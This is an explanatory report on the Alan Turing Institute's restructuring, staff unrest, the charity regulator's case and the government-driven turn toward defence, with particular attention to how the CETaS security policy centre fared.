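# CETaS in the Alan Turing Institute's crisis and turn to defence

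## What were the Turing and CETaS before the crisis?

The Alan Turing Institute ("the Turing") is the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is one of its research centres and works on UK security policy. From 2024 the Turing went through a restructuring, a staff revolt, a complaint to the charity regulator and a change of chief executive. During this period, in July 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Turing to put defence and national security first. Whether that moved CETaS to the top of the institute depends partly on where the centre started and how much control the government already had over the Turing.

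### A charity on public money

The Turing began in March 2015, after the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, recommended a national institute for data science. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) founded it with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which is now part of the state research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Its remit expanded to include AI in 2017.

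The Turing is a registered charity and a company limited by guarantee, so it has members instead of shareholders. Its members are those six founders. The charity's object is to further education for the public benefit, particularly through research, knowledge exchange and public engagement in data science, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24*. A board of trustees sets the institute's direction and approves its budget. No minister appoints the trustees. EPSRC's Kedar Pandya advises the board but is not a trustee, according to a footnote in the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025).

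The Turing looks less independent in its finances than in its constitution. In the year to March 2024 it took in £45 million, including £20.4 million from research councils (nearly all from EPSRC) and £11.4 million from research partnerships. Another £10.3 million came through Turing Innovations Limited, a trading subsidiary that holds the institute's commercial partnership with UK defence and security bodies. This subsidiary was therefore already bringing in more than a fifth of the Turing's income over a year before Kyle's intervention. The Turing spent £53 million in 2023–24 and covered the gap mostly from money it had set aside earlier.

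In April 2024 UKRI awarded the Turing £100 million of core funding over five years, its first multi-year core grant since 2015. The grant averages £20 million a year. Some press reports have wrongly called it £100 million a year, which would be more than twice the institute's whole annual income of £45 million. UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* listed defence and national security among the challenges that the Turing would work on, and praised its long record with the defence and security agencies.

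The core grant matters more than its share of income suggests because it pays for the executive, the lawyers, the IT and the rent at the British Library, costs that outside partners seldom want to cover. The Turing's independence was nominal in the sense that a charity can turn down a project grant and carry on, but would struggle to do so after losing the grant that keeps its offices open.

### The 2024 review

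The funding followed a five-yearly review, published as EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024). Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel, which interviewed staff, partners and outsiders during 2023. The panel found clear value in the Turing's work and strong evidence of high-quality research. It recommended five more years of core funding at no less than £15 million a year, the rate at the time. The eventual settlement was a third higher than that minimum.

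The panel attached four conditions: a new governance structure, a clearer account of the strategy, a plan for carrying it out, and a financial plan for the next five years. It was most worried about governance. Under the founding agreement, every board member could veto a decision, and the board got involved in operational matters, which slowed change. The founding universities kept this veto although they no longer contributed core funding. Some researchers elsewhere felt shut out of what was supposed to be a national institute.

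The Turing acted on this in February 2024, before the review was public, when its members adopted new constitutional documents. Each founder can still nominate a shortlist for one trustee, but the board chooses. There must be at least as many independent trustees as founders' nominees, and the independent chair has a casting vote.

That reform reduced the universities' control over the institute but did little to reduce the government's. The panel wanted an institute free of "corporate or other vested interests", and it saw a possible tension between that independence and income from large stakeholders. On the government's role, it mostly asked ministers and funders to say so if they expected advising government to be one of the institute's primary roles. None of the four conditions covered what would happen if the core funder and the trustees disagreed.

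The panel also found it hard to work out how the Turing had used its core funding, and UKRI's funding auditors gave it only "limited assurance", partly because staff had not filled in timesheets consistently. Some academics saw the institute as a rival for grants, or thought a single university could have done much of its research. The panel could not tell which existing programmes would close under Turing 2.0, the new strategy that narrowed the institute's focus to health, environment, and defence and security.

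The panel picked CETaS as an example of work that added something to UK research, because it brought policymakers together with researchers from many disciplines in a way that ordinary project grants would not easily support. This praise calls for some caution, because two of the panel's seven external members, counting the chair, came from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm and a partner of the Turing's defence programme. An annex also lists the defence partnership, including CETaS, among the institute's "Jewels in the Crown", but it repeats the Turing's own submission. Still, the passage in the main text is the panel's own judgement and gives a reason, and the panel also criticised other parts of the institute.

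### Where CETaS came from

The Turing launched CETaS in June 2022, a few months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the war shaped how officials presented the centre. Gordon Corera covered the launch for the BBC in a story that SLPI reposted as *New UK center will help fight information war*. Officials told the BBC that the centre would help build expertise outside government, including in open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as satellite images and social media videos. Paul Killworth, the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security, argued that only governments could do this kind of analysis a decade or so earlier, but that outside specialists could now help investigate false claims.

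Two papers came out with the launch, according to techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022). One, by two anonymous government officials, dealt with disinformation in the war. The other, written jointly with the defence think tank RUSI, was more critical of the government. It described open-source work in Whitehall as fragmented and called for it to become a core intelligence discipline. In it, one official estimated that open sources supplied 35% of intelligence but received 1% of the funding that went to classified sources. The paper illustrates the centre's work, in which people with access to government described a problem inside it and advised on what to change.

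The centre's stated mission was to inform UK security policy through evidence-based, interdisciplinary research on emerging technology. It sat within the Turing's existing defence and security programme, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023). That programme had a strategic partnership with GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), Dstl and the Ministry of Defence, and MI5 later joined the partnership.

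According to Loughborough University's *Tim Watson named as Alan Turing Institute director*, Tim Watson joined in January 2022 as programme director and went on to lead the defence and national security "grand challenge", the Turing's name for each of its three priority areas. Under Watson, Alexander Babuta led the policy side. DGI's conference biography, *Alexander Babuta*, gives the title as Theme Lead for National Security and Technology Policy. Babuta had earlier been lead researcher on a RUSI project about AI and national security sponsored by GCHQ, so GCHQ was sponsoring this kind of research before CETaS existed. The 2024–25 annual report lists Watson on the institute's Science Executive Team, which has no separate seat for CETaS.

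The BBC called CETaS "government-funded", and the centre's reports credit the defence and security programme for support. Government bodies also commissioned individual projects. There appears to be no public figure for the centre's own budget or headcount before July 2025, and the Turing's published income figures do not separate it from that programme. Nine people signed the two reports described below, but this is not a reliable guide to staff numbers, since bylines can include outside collaborators and omit staff who were working on other projects.

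### What it produced

GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces intelligence assessments for government, commissioned one of the centre's most prominent projects. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how analysts should present intelligence to senior decision-makers when machine learning or a language model has helped to produce it. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups across the intelligence agencies and assessment bodies. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which senior officials had to respond to AI-based reporting in a simulated scenario.

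The research found that AI can pick out patterns in more data than people could read, so analysts who refuse to use it risk breaching their profession's standard of comprehensive coverage. But its outputs are probabilities, often from systems that nobody can fully explain, and they add to the uncertainty already in intelligence work. The decision-makers were more confident in AI's ability to identify an event than in its ability to work out the cause. They trusted it more when a source that did not rely on AI agreed. Their technical knowledge varied widely.

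Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- guidance from the government's head of intelligence assessment, with standard wording for AI-related caveats
- final assessments that a non-technical reader can follow, with the technical detail available on request
- a study of what training analysts need
- basic training for the decision-makers and their staff
- short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings
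- formal accreditation for AI systems used in intelligence analysis

All six are changes that officials would have to make to how they work. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to consider the findings carefully, which committed the government to little.

The UK government called CETaS "independent" in *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, its press release on the report. The director of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee co-signed the foreword, though the authors stated that the views were their own. The commission also settled a good deal in advance, since a project on how to present AI-derived intelligence assumes that agencies will use it. The findings could still be right, and several are unflattering to the people who asked for the work. But CETaS's influence came from being close to its customers, so a change in what they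 wanted would affect it quickly.

*The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023) looked at the security risks of systems that produce text, images and sound. The team consulted more than 50 experts, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights unintended risks to national security in generative AI*. The report described deliberate misuse, but also the damage people could do by trusting AI output too much or by rushing to adopt a tool for fear of missing out. Its main recommendation was a "socio-technical" approach to evaluation, in which testers look at the people and institutions around a system as well as the system itself. A later CETaS briefing paper, *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, applied the same idea to criminals and other hostile users, and examined how ready they were to adopt the technology and what held them back.

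In January 2023 the centre also ran a workshop with the government on long-term national security risks from AI. It worked with the Turing's safe and ethical AI programme on police use of facial recognition, and a workshop with the Metropolitan Police that October became the basis for written evidence to a House of Lords committee.

### The engineers next door

CETaS was one of three centres in the Turing's defence programme. The other two, which did quite different work, were the Defence Artificial Intelligence Research centre (DARe) and the AI for Cyber Defence Research Centre. DARe, which Dstl funded, developed technical methods for protecting AI systems from attack. With the US non-profit MITRE, it published two playbooks, one on simulating attacks on an AI system to find its weak points and one on defending it. It was also working on ways to protect the AI detectors that catch malicious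 software on Android phones. The UK government's 2022 launch notice, *Launching the Defence Centre for AI Research*, which apparently describes DARe under an earlier name, forecast at least five to eight new academic posts. By 2025 the wider programme was also building a tool called Smoke and Mirrors, which imitates the control systems of a power grid or water plant to reveal what malicious software is designed to do.

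CETaS and DARe both worked on deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio), but CETaS worked on policy and DARe on the technology. CETaS wrote for policymakers about the threat and possible responses, work that succeeds if it helps a minister or an agency make a better decision. Researchers from DARe and the University of Strathclyde tested a mathematical technique for spotting anomalies in images, which might one day be used to detect fakes.

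Their roles overlapped. *Cyber resilience of the UKs critical national infrastructure* (2024), a House of Commons transcript, records evidence that Vasilios Mavroudis of the cyber defence centre gave to MPs in April 2024, so technical staff advised policymakers too. CETaS also employs technologists. But the jobs require different skills. In August 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a CETaS researcher who could explain complex material to a non-expert policy audience. The notice listed data analysis, which DARe would probably require, as "desirable but not essential".

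A minister who asks the Turing for more defence AI could therefore get it entirely from the technical centres. The extra money would appear in the accounts as defence and security income, and CETaS might receive none of it.

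## Why did staff lose confidence in the Turing's leadership?

The Alan Turing Institute chose defence as a priority in its strategy *Turing 2.0* (2023), more than two years before Kyle told it to. It published the strategy in March 2023, when Adrian Smith was chief executive. Jean Innes took over that July and inherited the plan. Douglas Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, chaired the trustees before and after she took over. Most of the staff anger that followed was about how Innes and Gurr carried out the plan.

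### How Turing 2.0 worked

The institute had previously organised its research into programmes of different sizes, some devoted to one field and others spanning several. Turing 2.0 replaced them with three grand challenges in health, environment and defence. Each challenge would contain "missions", narrower problems with a clear target, and each mission would need a set of projects. An early example of a defence mission was using AI to defend critical national computer systems without waiting for human operators.

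A subject could become a grand challenge only if it mattered a great deal to society or the economy, AI could transform it, and the UK could build a lasting advantage in it. The case for defence was brief: protecting the country is a government's first duty, AI increasingly affects how to do it, and the UK needs a capability of its own.

These tests left a lot to judgement, since most serious social problems would pass the first. In the strategy, the Turing also promised to inform public debate about AI, including its ethics, and to advise policymakers. Someone working on AI ethics at the Turing in 2023 could reasonably have concluded from the strategy that their work had a future there.

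The institute sorted through its projects later. In March 2025 Innes gave an interview, which Slashdot excerpted in *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. According to the excerpt, the institute would shut or offload almost a quarter of its 101 initiatives. (The institute's later figure of 78 also includes completed projects.) Innes argued that advances in AI had overtaken an institute founded for data science, and that it should work on a few problems where it could have a practical effect. In the institute's 2024–25 annual report, Innes added that the closures did not reflect on the quality of the work.

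After the research projects, management reviewed the operational teams. By August 2025 it had told about 50 people, roughly 10% of the workforce, that they were at risk of redundancy, according to The Guardian's *Staff at UK's top AI institute complain to watchdog* (2025). An at-risk notice does not always lead to redundancy. But some staff had already received notice of compulsory redundancy by the end of March, and the accounts for that year set aside £0.2 million for them.

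The restructuring had a financial purpose as well as a scientific one. The Turing ran a deficit of £9.2 million in 2024–25, after £8.8 million the year before. Management attributed the deficit to starting new projects while still reviewing the old ones, and covered it from reserves. It expected the restructuring to return the charity to surplus.

The Guardian also published the fullest list of what was going. The projects due to close included:

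- AI systems to detect online harms
- AI tools to help policymakers deal with inequality and affordability in housing
- research measuring how major policy decisions, such as lockdowns, affected health inequality
- an AI-based analysis of how the government and the media interact
- a project on social bias in AI outcomes

The institute was also pausing a study of how AI might affect human rights and democracy, and research towards a global approach to AI ethics.

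The health inequality project is on this list even though health was one of the three grand challenges, so being in a favoured field evidently did not protect a project. The health work the Turing featured in its annual report was mostly technical, especially "digital twins" of patients' hearts, which are computer models that doctors could use to plan treatment. The closures fell heavily on research into how AI and policy affect society, which staff could not have predicted from the names of the three challenges alone.

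### The two letters of 2024

Staff first protested over appointments, before the list of closures existed. The Turing named four directors of science and innovation to run its new structure, a step it called a "key milestone", according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute hits 'key milestone' in AI strategy*. All four were men. BusinessCloud later reported that more than 180 staff signed a letter in March 2024 that criticised the lack of gender diversity in the senior leadership and questioned whether the institute took inclusion seriously. If the signatories were all employees, that was probably more than a third of the workforce. Tim Watson, the head of the defence programme, holds one of the director titles.

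The second letter, sent to the board of trustees in December 2024, had 93 signatories and covered a much wider range of concerns than the first. The Guardian reported that the signatories warned that cost cuts were putting the institute's reputation at risk. BusinessCloud listed concerns about governance, transparency, strategic direction, expected redundancies and, again, diversity.

The phrase "no confidence" may not appear in this letter, though people often call it the "letter of no confidence". The article that Slashdot excerpted three months later described staff as expressing "loss of confidence" in the leadership. The BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* used "lack of confidence". The stronger "no confidence" appears in August 2025, in the Guardian's account of what staff told the charity regulator, and then in BusinessCloud. None of these outlets quotes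 it from the letter. Personnel Today applied "no confidence" to the letter with 180 signatories, apparently confusing the two letters.

"No confidence" is therefore best treated as a later label. The phrase suggests a formal vote or a demand for resignations, and the press accounts of the December letter mention neither. The accounts do support the claim that 93 people wrote to the trustees to say they had lost faith in the institute's leaders.

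### The complaint to the regulator

Senior people continued to leave in 2025. Jonathan Starck, the chief technology officer, left in May after less than eight months. Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, who had long run what the BBC described as a successful programme to help public bodies use AI, resigned in July. Kyle's letter arrived the same month and raised the possibility of reviewing the Turing's long-term funding.

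In August a group of current staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They did so anonymously, citing "a well-founded fear of retaliation". The complaint set out eight concerns. The BBC and the Guardian did not print the full list, but between them they reported these allegations, which may not match the original headings one for one:

- The trustees had failed in core legal duties, including setting strategy and ensuring accountability.
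- The institute was failing to deliver its charitable mission.
- Its funding was at risk, and unnamed industry partners had privately raised concerns.
- Spending decisions lacked transparency, measurable results and evidence of oversight by trustees.
- The internal culture was one of fear, exclusion and defensiveness.
- The board had not properly overseen a run of senior departures and appointments under Innes.
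- The institute had lost credibility with staff, funders, partners and the public.
- Staff had raised these problems with the leadership, including Gurr, and nothing meaningful had happened.

The departures did happen, and the annual report records that the chief operating officer left in July 2024, ten months before Starck. The UKRI auditors' limited assurance about the core grant supports the complaint about accountability, but it falls well short of showing that anyone misused public money, which is how the BBC summarised the allegation. The warning of collapse was a forecast that depended on the government withdrawing its money. The trustees judged in the annual report that the charity could keep going for at least another year.

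The Turing replied that the Commission had not contacted it about any complaint and that it was making "substantial organisational change" to fulfil its role. Gurr and Innes then wrote to staff. According to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*, they acknowledged a "challenging" few months, said they believed in openness, and linked to the whistleblowing guidelines, but did not directly answer the accusations of a toxic culture. The whistleblowers called the response "performative".

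The institute also said in its defence that an independent investigation into a whistleblowing complaint made to UKRI in 2024 had found no concerns. UKRI, the institute's funder, did not carry out that investigation. It told Civil Society (*Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*, 2025) that it had passed the complaint to the Turing's own whistleblowing team because the institute is a separate legal entity.

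An outside investigator may still have done the work, since the Turing's whistleblowing policy allows for one. But under the policy, the results go to a committee of trustees and to members of the executive team. When a complaint is about trustees and executives, that makes the process less independent than the statement implied. The Turing's claim may well be accurate, but it should not persuade anyone who already doubted the leadership.

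The Charity Commission first assessed whether it had any role. By early September it had opened a regulatory compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure*. The Commission uses these cases to examine concerns about a charity without opening a statutory inquiry, its more serious form of investigation. In March 2026 it gave the trustees formal advice and closed the case without opening an inquiry.

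The leadership could point out that the regulator had looked at serious allegations and decided against its most serious response, while the complainants could point out that it had formally advised the trustees when it could have closed the case without doing so. The outcome does not establish that the allegations of misspending or retaliation were true, but it does not clear the Turing either.

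### Did the institute's failings justify the cuts?

The technology writer Alex Chalmers made the most detailed case against the old Turing in an essay that Muffett (2025) reposted as *How not to build an AI Institute*. Chalmers blamed the institute's design. Academics kept their main jobs at their universities and often gave the Turing no more than a couple of days a week, so it never built up its own team. The founding universities expected to get back more money than they paid in. In 2019, by Chalmers's figures, the original five contributed £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants.

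Chalmers also argued that the institute missed the rise of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and that its output did not mention them until early 2023. Meanwhile, it published a lot on ethics and responsibility that restated familiar problems. One former government insider told Chalmers that the Turing took 18 months to finish a Covid analysis that a competent team could have done in one month, and that it was useless by then.

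Writing in UnHerd (2025) after the complaint, Chalmers argued more bluntly that the critics were people whose projects had been cut, and that giving in to them would take the institute further from what the government wanted. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called for the Turing to be dismantled and rebuilt with new trustees, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from 'ground up', says think tank* (2025). The think tank also accused the institute of ignoring defence, which is hard to reconcile with the income from its defence partnership.

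Much of Chalmers's evidence comes from anonymous insiders, but Innes accepted the main charge, that the Turing was spread too thin. Chalmers argues convincingly for fewer projects, but answers the staff's complaints much less well. Resentment over lost projects cannot explain the letter about the four appointments, because it came before the closures. People with something to lose can still be right about poor oversight. BusinessCloud reported that staff found the closures abrupt and badly communicated, which could be true even if every closure was correct.

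In UnHerd, Chalmers also criticised the leadership, accusing Gurr and Innes of playing the government and EPSRC off against each other until the attention faded. After Innes announced her resignation in September 2025, a current employee told Times Higher Education (*UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, 2025) that her departure would not be enough, because some board members and executives had been in post for years before she arrived. By then, many supporters and many opponents of the cuts distrusted the Turing's leaders, though they disagreed about what it should study.

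### What the cuts did to CETaS

The Guardian's list of closures and pauses includes no CETaS projects, and the 2024–25 annual report lists the centre as part of the institute's current defence work. Neither source breaks down the 50 at-risk posts by team, so they don't show whether any were at CETaS.

Press accounts of the two protest letters do not say which teams the signatories came from, and the people who complained to the Commission were anonymous. Chalmers warned in UnHerd that the Turing might lose "disillusioned" defence and security specialists, but gave no names or numbers and did not connect them with the complaint.

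Some of the closed work was related to CETaS's subjects. CETaS studied AI-generated disinformation in elections and the criminal use of generative AI, and a project on detecting online harms could easily cover some of the same material. But that project was building detection systems, while CETaS advised officials on threats and responses. The paused research on human rights and AI ethics was also related to the centre's work, since CETaS had worked with the Turing's safe and ethical AI programme on police facial recognition. The Guardian does not say whether that programme ran either of the paused projects.

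Chalmers described the defence programme as "ringfenced", with its own team and research agenda. That fits with its partnership money arriving through a separate company, though Chalmers gave no budget to show how strong the protection was. Ringfencing would also help explain why CETaS stayed in the portfolio while the Turing was closing other policy research. Leaders allegedly told a staff meeting after Innes's resignation that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy, according to Times Higher Education. CETaS also worked on policy, but its customers included GCHQ and other security bodies.

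## What did Peter Kyle demand, and what did the Turing change?

In early July 2025 Kyle wrote to Doug Gurr, the Turing's chair, asking for a change of direction. Politico broke the story, and other outlets quoted much of the letter. The government had its own reasons to want more defence AI that summer. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had committed the UK to a Nato target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035, and a government defence review had called for the armed forces to use more AI, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. When asked whether money for the Turing would count towards the target, Downing Street said only that part of the 5% would cover investments in the resilience of society.

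### What the letter asked for

Kyle's main demand was that the Turing should "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", as Villegas (2025) reported in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*. Sovereign capabilities here are AI systems that the UK can build, run or control without another country's permission. The term could cover much civilian work, such as a British language model for hospitals, so the demand was broader than it appeared from the headlines.

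Kyle praised the institute's defence work only in general terms, and wanted the Turing to build on its "existing strengths". He promised that the government would keep the Turing's research funding from national security and defence at the current level for three years, place more defence and security staff there, and supply a new set of research problems.

This offer contained no extra money. If Kyle meant the same amount in cash terms, inflation would reduce its value. Unless the Turing found new partners, it would have to fund any growth in defence work from its core grant, leaving less for its other work. The government would also choose more of the Turing's research questions.

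In the passages that the press quoted, Kyle asked for more defence research but did not name CETaS or say whether he meant engineering, policy advice or both. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* mentions CETaS alongside the two technical defence centres, but in its own description of the Turing's current work.

Kyle was more specific about the institute's non-defence work, which "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus and strengthen sovereign AI. He also wanted research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do. Academics had made a similar complaint to the 2024 review.

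Taken literally, Kyle's sentence about reorientation excluded health or environmental research that did nothing for security or sovereignty. But he also wrote that the Turing should keep receiving the money it needed to "deliver Turing 2.0", a strategy that gave health and environment the same status as defence. The institute probably could not have carried out both the reorientation and the strategy in full.

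Kyle wanted an executive team with a "relevant background and sector knowledge" too. Much of the senior team had already gone. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, had told the House of Lords in May that three of the four science and innovation directors had resigned, according to Parallel Parliament's *Science and Innovation* (2025). (He also called the December 2024 staff letter one of "no confidence", some months before the newspapers did.)

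In the letter, Kyle also made further government investment depend on "delivery of the vision" and said the longer-term funding could be reviewed in 2026. When he wrote, the Turing was little more than a year into its five-year grant.

### How a minister can steer a charity

Kyle could not order any of this, because the trustees set the Turing's strategy. He acknowledged in the letter that the institute was independent, but argued that its reliance on public funding made value for money imperative.

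Kyle's influence came from the Turing's grant, because his department funds UKRI, which funds the Turing. He had no vote among the trustees, but they have to keep the charity solvent, so a credible threat to that money changes what a prudent trustee would decide. Defence research can also fit within the charity's educational object, so the trustees could agree to most of what Kyle wanted without changing the constitution.

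Chalmers thought this influence was weak. He argued in UnHerd on 14 August that EPSRC held most of the power and was determined not to appear to be responding to political pressure. He said the Turing had decided to ignore the letter. The next day, the Turing published a reply that accepted Kyle's main demand.

On 18 September Lord Vallance, the science minister, said in a written answer to peers that the government was working closely with the Turing and its funder, UKRI, to deliver Kyle's vision, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). A day later he answered a question about the possible closure of the Turing's public policy programme, whose two directors had left in July. This time he stressed that the Turing was independent and was handling its consultations internally, according to a second answer on Parallel Parliament.

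The two answers are technically compatible. But the government claimed a role in the institute's new direction and none in the closures, which made it difficult to hold anyone to account for the overall result.

### The reply, and the resignation

Gurr and Innes told Kyle that the Turing would "step up" its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities. They promised closer relationships with those communities at executive and board level, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK govs defence security and sovereignty AI* reported that they had also set up a working group of senior officials and Turing staff, which had already picked some areas to start on.

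The institute did not give Kyle everything he wanted. Gurr maintained that defence should not be its "sole focus", according to Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*. Health and environmental research would continue where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders, so projects that neither ministers nor donors wanted had no such assurance. Times Higher Education understood that, a few weeks later, Gurr and other leaders gave staff mixed messages at a meeting, saying that health and environment work might continue on non-government money, and then that the institute needed to focus on the government's priorities.

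Innes announced her resignation on 4 September. She said the transformation programme was nearly finished and the next stage needed new leadership. She would stay until the programme ended later that year, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025), and Gurr thanked her for a "major contribution".

Others saw the resignation as the result of pressure. The BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat* reported it alongside Kyle's threat, the staff unrest and the complaint to the Charity Commission, without attributing it to a single cause. The staff behind the complaint called the resignation a "first step" and wanted an overhaul of the board and the rest of the executive. In its comment to the BBC, Kyle's department repeated its line about value for money and did not thank Innes.

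These explanations are compatible, since Innes could have finished the restructuring and also concluded that neither the minister nor the staff wanted her to run what came next. There is no public evidence that Kyle asked for her to go. But two months earlier he had asked for leaders with a different background, and the trustees now looked for someone close to that description. According to Electronic Specifier's *CEO of Alan Turing Institute steps down amid strategic shift*, they wanted the next chief executive to deepen the institute's work with defence and security partners and to strengthen its leadership expertise in the field, including on the board.

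Kyle left the department within days, becoming business secretary in that month's reshuffle, and Liz Kendall replaced him as technology secretary. The policy continued after he left, since Vallance gave his answer about delivering Kyle's vision after the reshuffle.

### How much of the October programme was new?

The Turing announced a new science and innovation programme at the end of October 2025. It still covered defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health, with a set of "high-impact missions" in each (Horton, 2025, *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*). The institute had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit.

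Most of the cuts would evidently have happened without Kyle's letter, although Computer Weekly presented the transformation, including the loss of the 78 projects, as a result of it. In April, three months before Kyle wrote, the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that the Turing would take forward 22 of its 104 projects, as the BBC reported in July. That left 82 to end or move elsewhere, slightly more than the October total of 78, though the two totals may not count exactly the same projects. Innes's earlier figure of almost a quarter to be shut or offloaded is consistent with this if most of the others were due to finish anyway.

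The main new commitment was a mission to develop tools to protect critical national infrastructure, such as energy, transport and utilities, from cyber attacks. Even this resembled the defence mission given as an example in the 2023 strategy. The Turing also planned to work more closely with defence and security bodies in the UK and abroad on AI security, "protective sensing" and assessing strategic threats.

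Kyle's influence is clearer in the board's choice of adviser. The board commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore, to advise on how the Turing could best support the government's ambitions for AI in defence, national security and intelligence. Crawford's recommendations were due in November, after the programme's launch, so the October plan was never going to be final on defence.

One peer asked how the government would stop the new cyber-defence work from affecting funding for non-defence research. In her November reply, also on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd said that health and environment were still grand challenges and welcomed the chair's commitment to "doubling down" on defence. She did not promise to protect the health and environment budgets.

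### A new chief executive and two verdicts from the funder

Girolami ran the Turing as acting chief executive until George Williamson arrived in May 2026. Williamson came from HMGCC, the government's national security engineering centre, so he had the kind of background Kyle had asked for. By October he was arguing publicly that the UK needs AI that nobody abroad can cut off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). Gurr had left by then. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'* linked his departure to a new job chairing the Competition and Markets Authority.

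The review of funding that Kyle had raised came before Williamson started. UKRI published the outcome of an independent midterm review on 2 April 2026, and UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed 'unsatisfactory' in review* (2026) applied that verdict to the whole institute. UKRI's own wording was narrower. In UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the funder credited the Turing with strong foundations and clear evidence of scientific excellence, but judged its strategic alignment and value for money to be "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended:

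- a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger governance and a more open way of setting priorities
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer engagement with key stakeholders, including places for them on the board
- a value for money framework agreed with EPSRC

Gurr and Innes had offered more defence work alongside health and environment, but the panel went further and recommended a single mission for the whole institute. How much this excludes depends on what "resilience" means. Preparing hospitals for a pandemic or towns for flooding could reasonably count, while a digital model of a patient's heart would be harder to justify. The Alan Turing Institute has adopted the word, describing its job in a 2026 advert for a chief scientific officer as tackling "systems-wide resilience challenges" that no single organisation could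 solve.

The Turing's poor mark for alignment may partly reflect a change in what the government wanted, rather than a decline in the institute's work. Defence was only one of several priorities when UKRI awarded the core grant, but the government had moved it to the top by the time the panel judged the Turing two years later. The criticism on value for money is harder to explain this way, because UKRI's auditors had doubts about the core grant well before Kyle became involved. However, UKRI did not explain in its summary how the panel measured value, and the recommendation to agree a framework suggests that the Turing and its funder had no settled way of measuring it.

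UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan and a set of "critical success factors", which independent assessors would then examine. Charlotte Deane, who leads on AI at UKRI, said the funder was prepared to make "difficult changes" where the national interest required them.

The next assessment was more favourable. On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" and thought the institute was on the right trajectory. This was apparently the assessment UKRI had promised in April. It is good news for Williamson, but making progress towards value for money is a weaker result than achieving it, and six months is too short to show whether a new research programme works.

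### The argument over narrowing the institute

Supporters of the change point to the Turing's poor record. According to UKTN, the Centre for British Progress, the think tank that wanted to dismantle and rebuild the institute, argued that it could play a "credible role" in the UK's AI, data and national security needs only after a complete overhaul of its leadership and governance. On this view, Kyle asked for too little, because he changed the institute's focus without dismantling it.

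Chalmers made the more specific case for defence. The UK relies on foreign labs and contractors for technology it may need in a war, and the Ministry of Defence has been slow to adopt AI. A well-funded institute outside government might do better on drones, sensors and electronic warfare. He also reported that people who work in AI respected the Turing's defence team more than the rest of it.

Part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Chalmers quoted a parliamentary committee that had found few defence AI applications "making it beyond small-scale experimentation" and into use by the armed forces. More research at the Turing would not fix this failure to buy and adopt technology unless the ministry also changed how it works. Placing more defence staff inside the institute, as Kyle proposed, might help a little.

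Louis Mosley, head of Palantir UK, told the BBC that the shift was a good idea because the country was in an AI arms race. Palantir supplies data software to the UK's armed forces, so Mosley has a commercial interest in military AI, though many people without such an interest share his view.

The opponents mostly accepted that the Turing should do some defence work. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, feared that the new focus would exclude many researchers and that people might stop seeing the Turing as the national institute for AI. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who co-chaired a government review of AI in 2017, also objected to the narrower focus. A current employee, who had consulted colleagues, told Times Higher Education that a single focus area was "too narrow" because AI is useful for many other national priorities.

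The Turing replied that its health and environment work would continue, and in October 2025 that was true. Clement-Jones exaggerated when he complained in September that defence was becoming "virtually the exclusive domain" of the institute, but his complaint looked more reasonable seven months later, when the panel called for a single mission.

Clement-Jones also worried about losing a source of "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI while the government was slow to regulate it. Chalmers would reply that the Turing's ethics work was not very good. Even if he is right, that is a reason to improve the work or give it to someone else, and Kyle proposed neither in the parts of his letter that the press quoted. A department spokesperson told Times Higher Education that the institute depended heavily on public money, so it was fair for the government to have "some kind of input".

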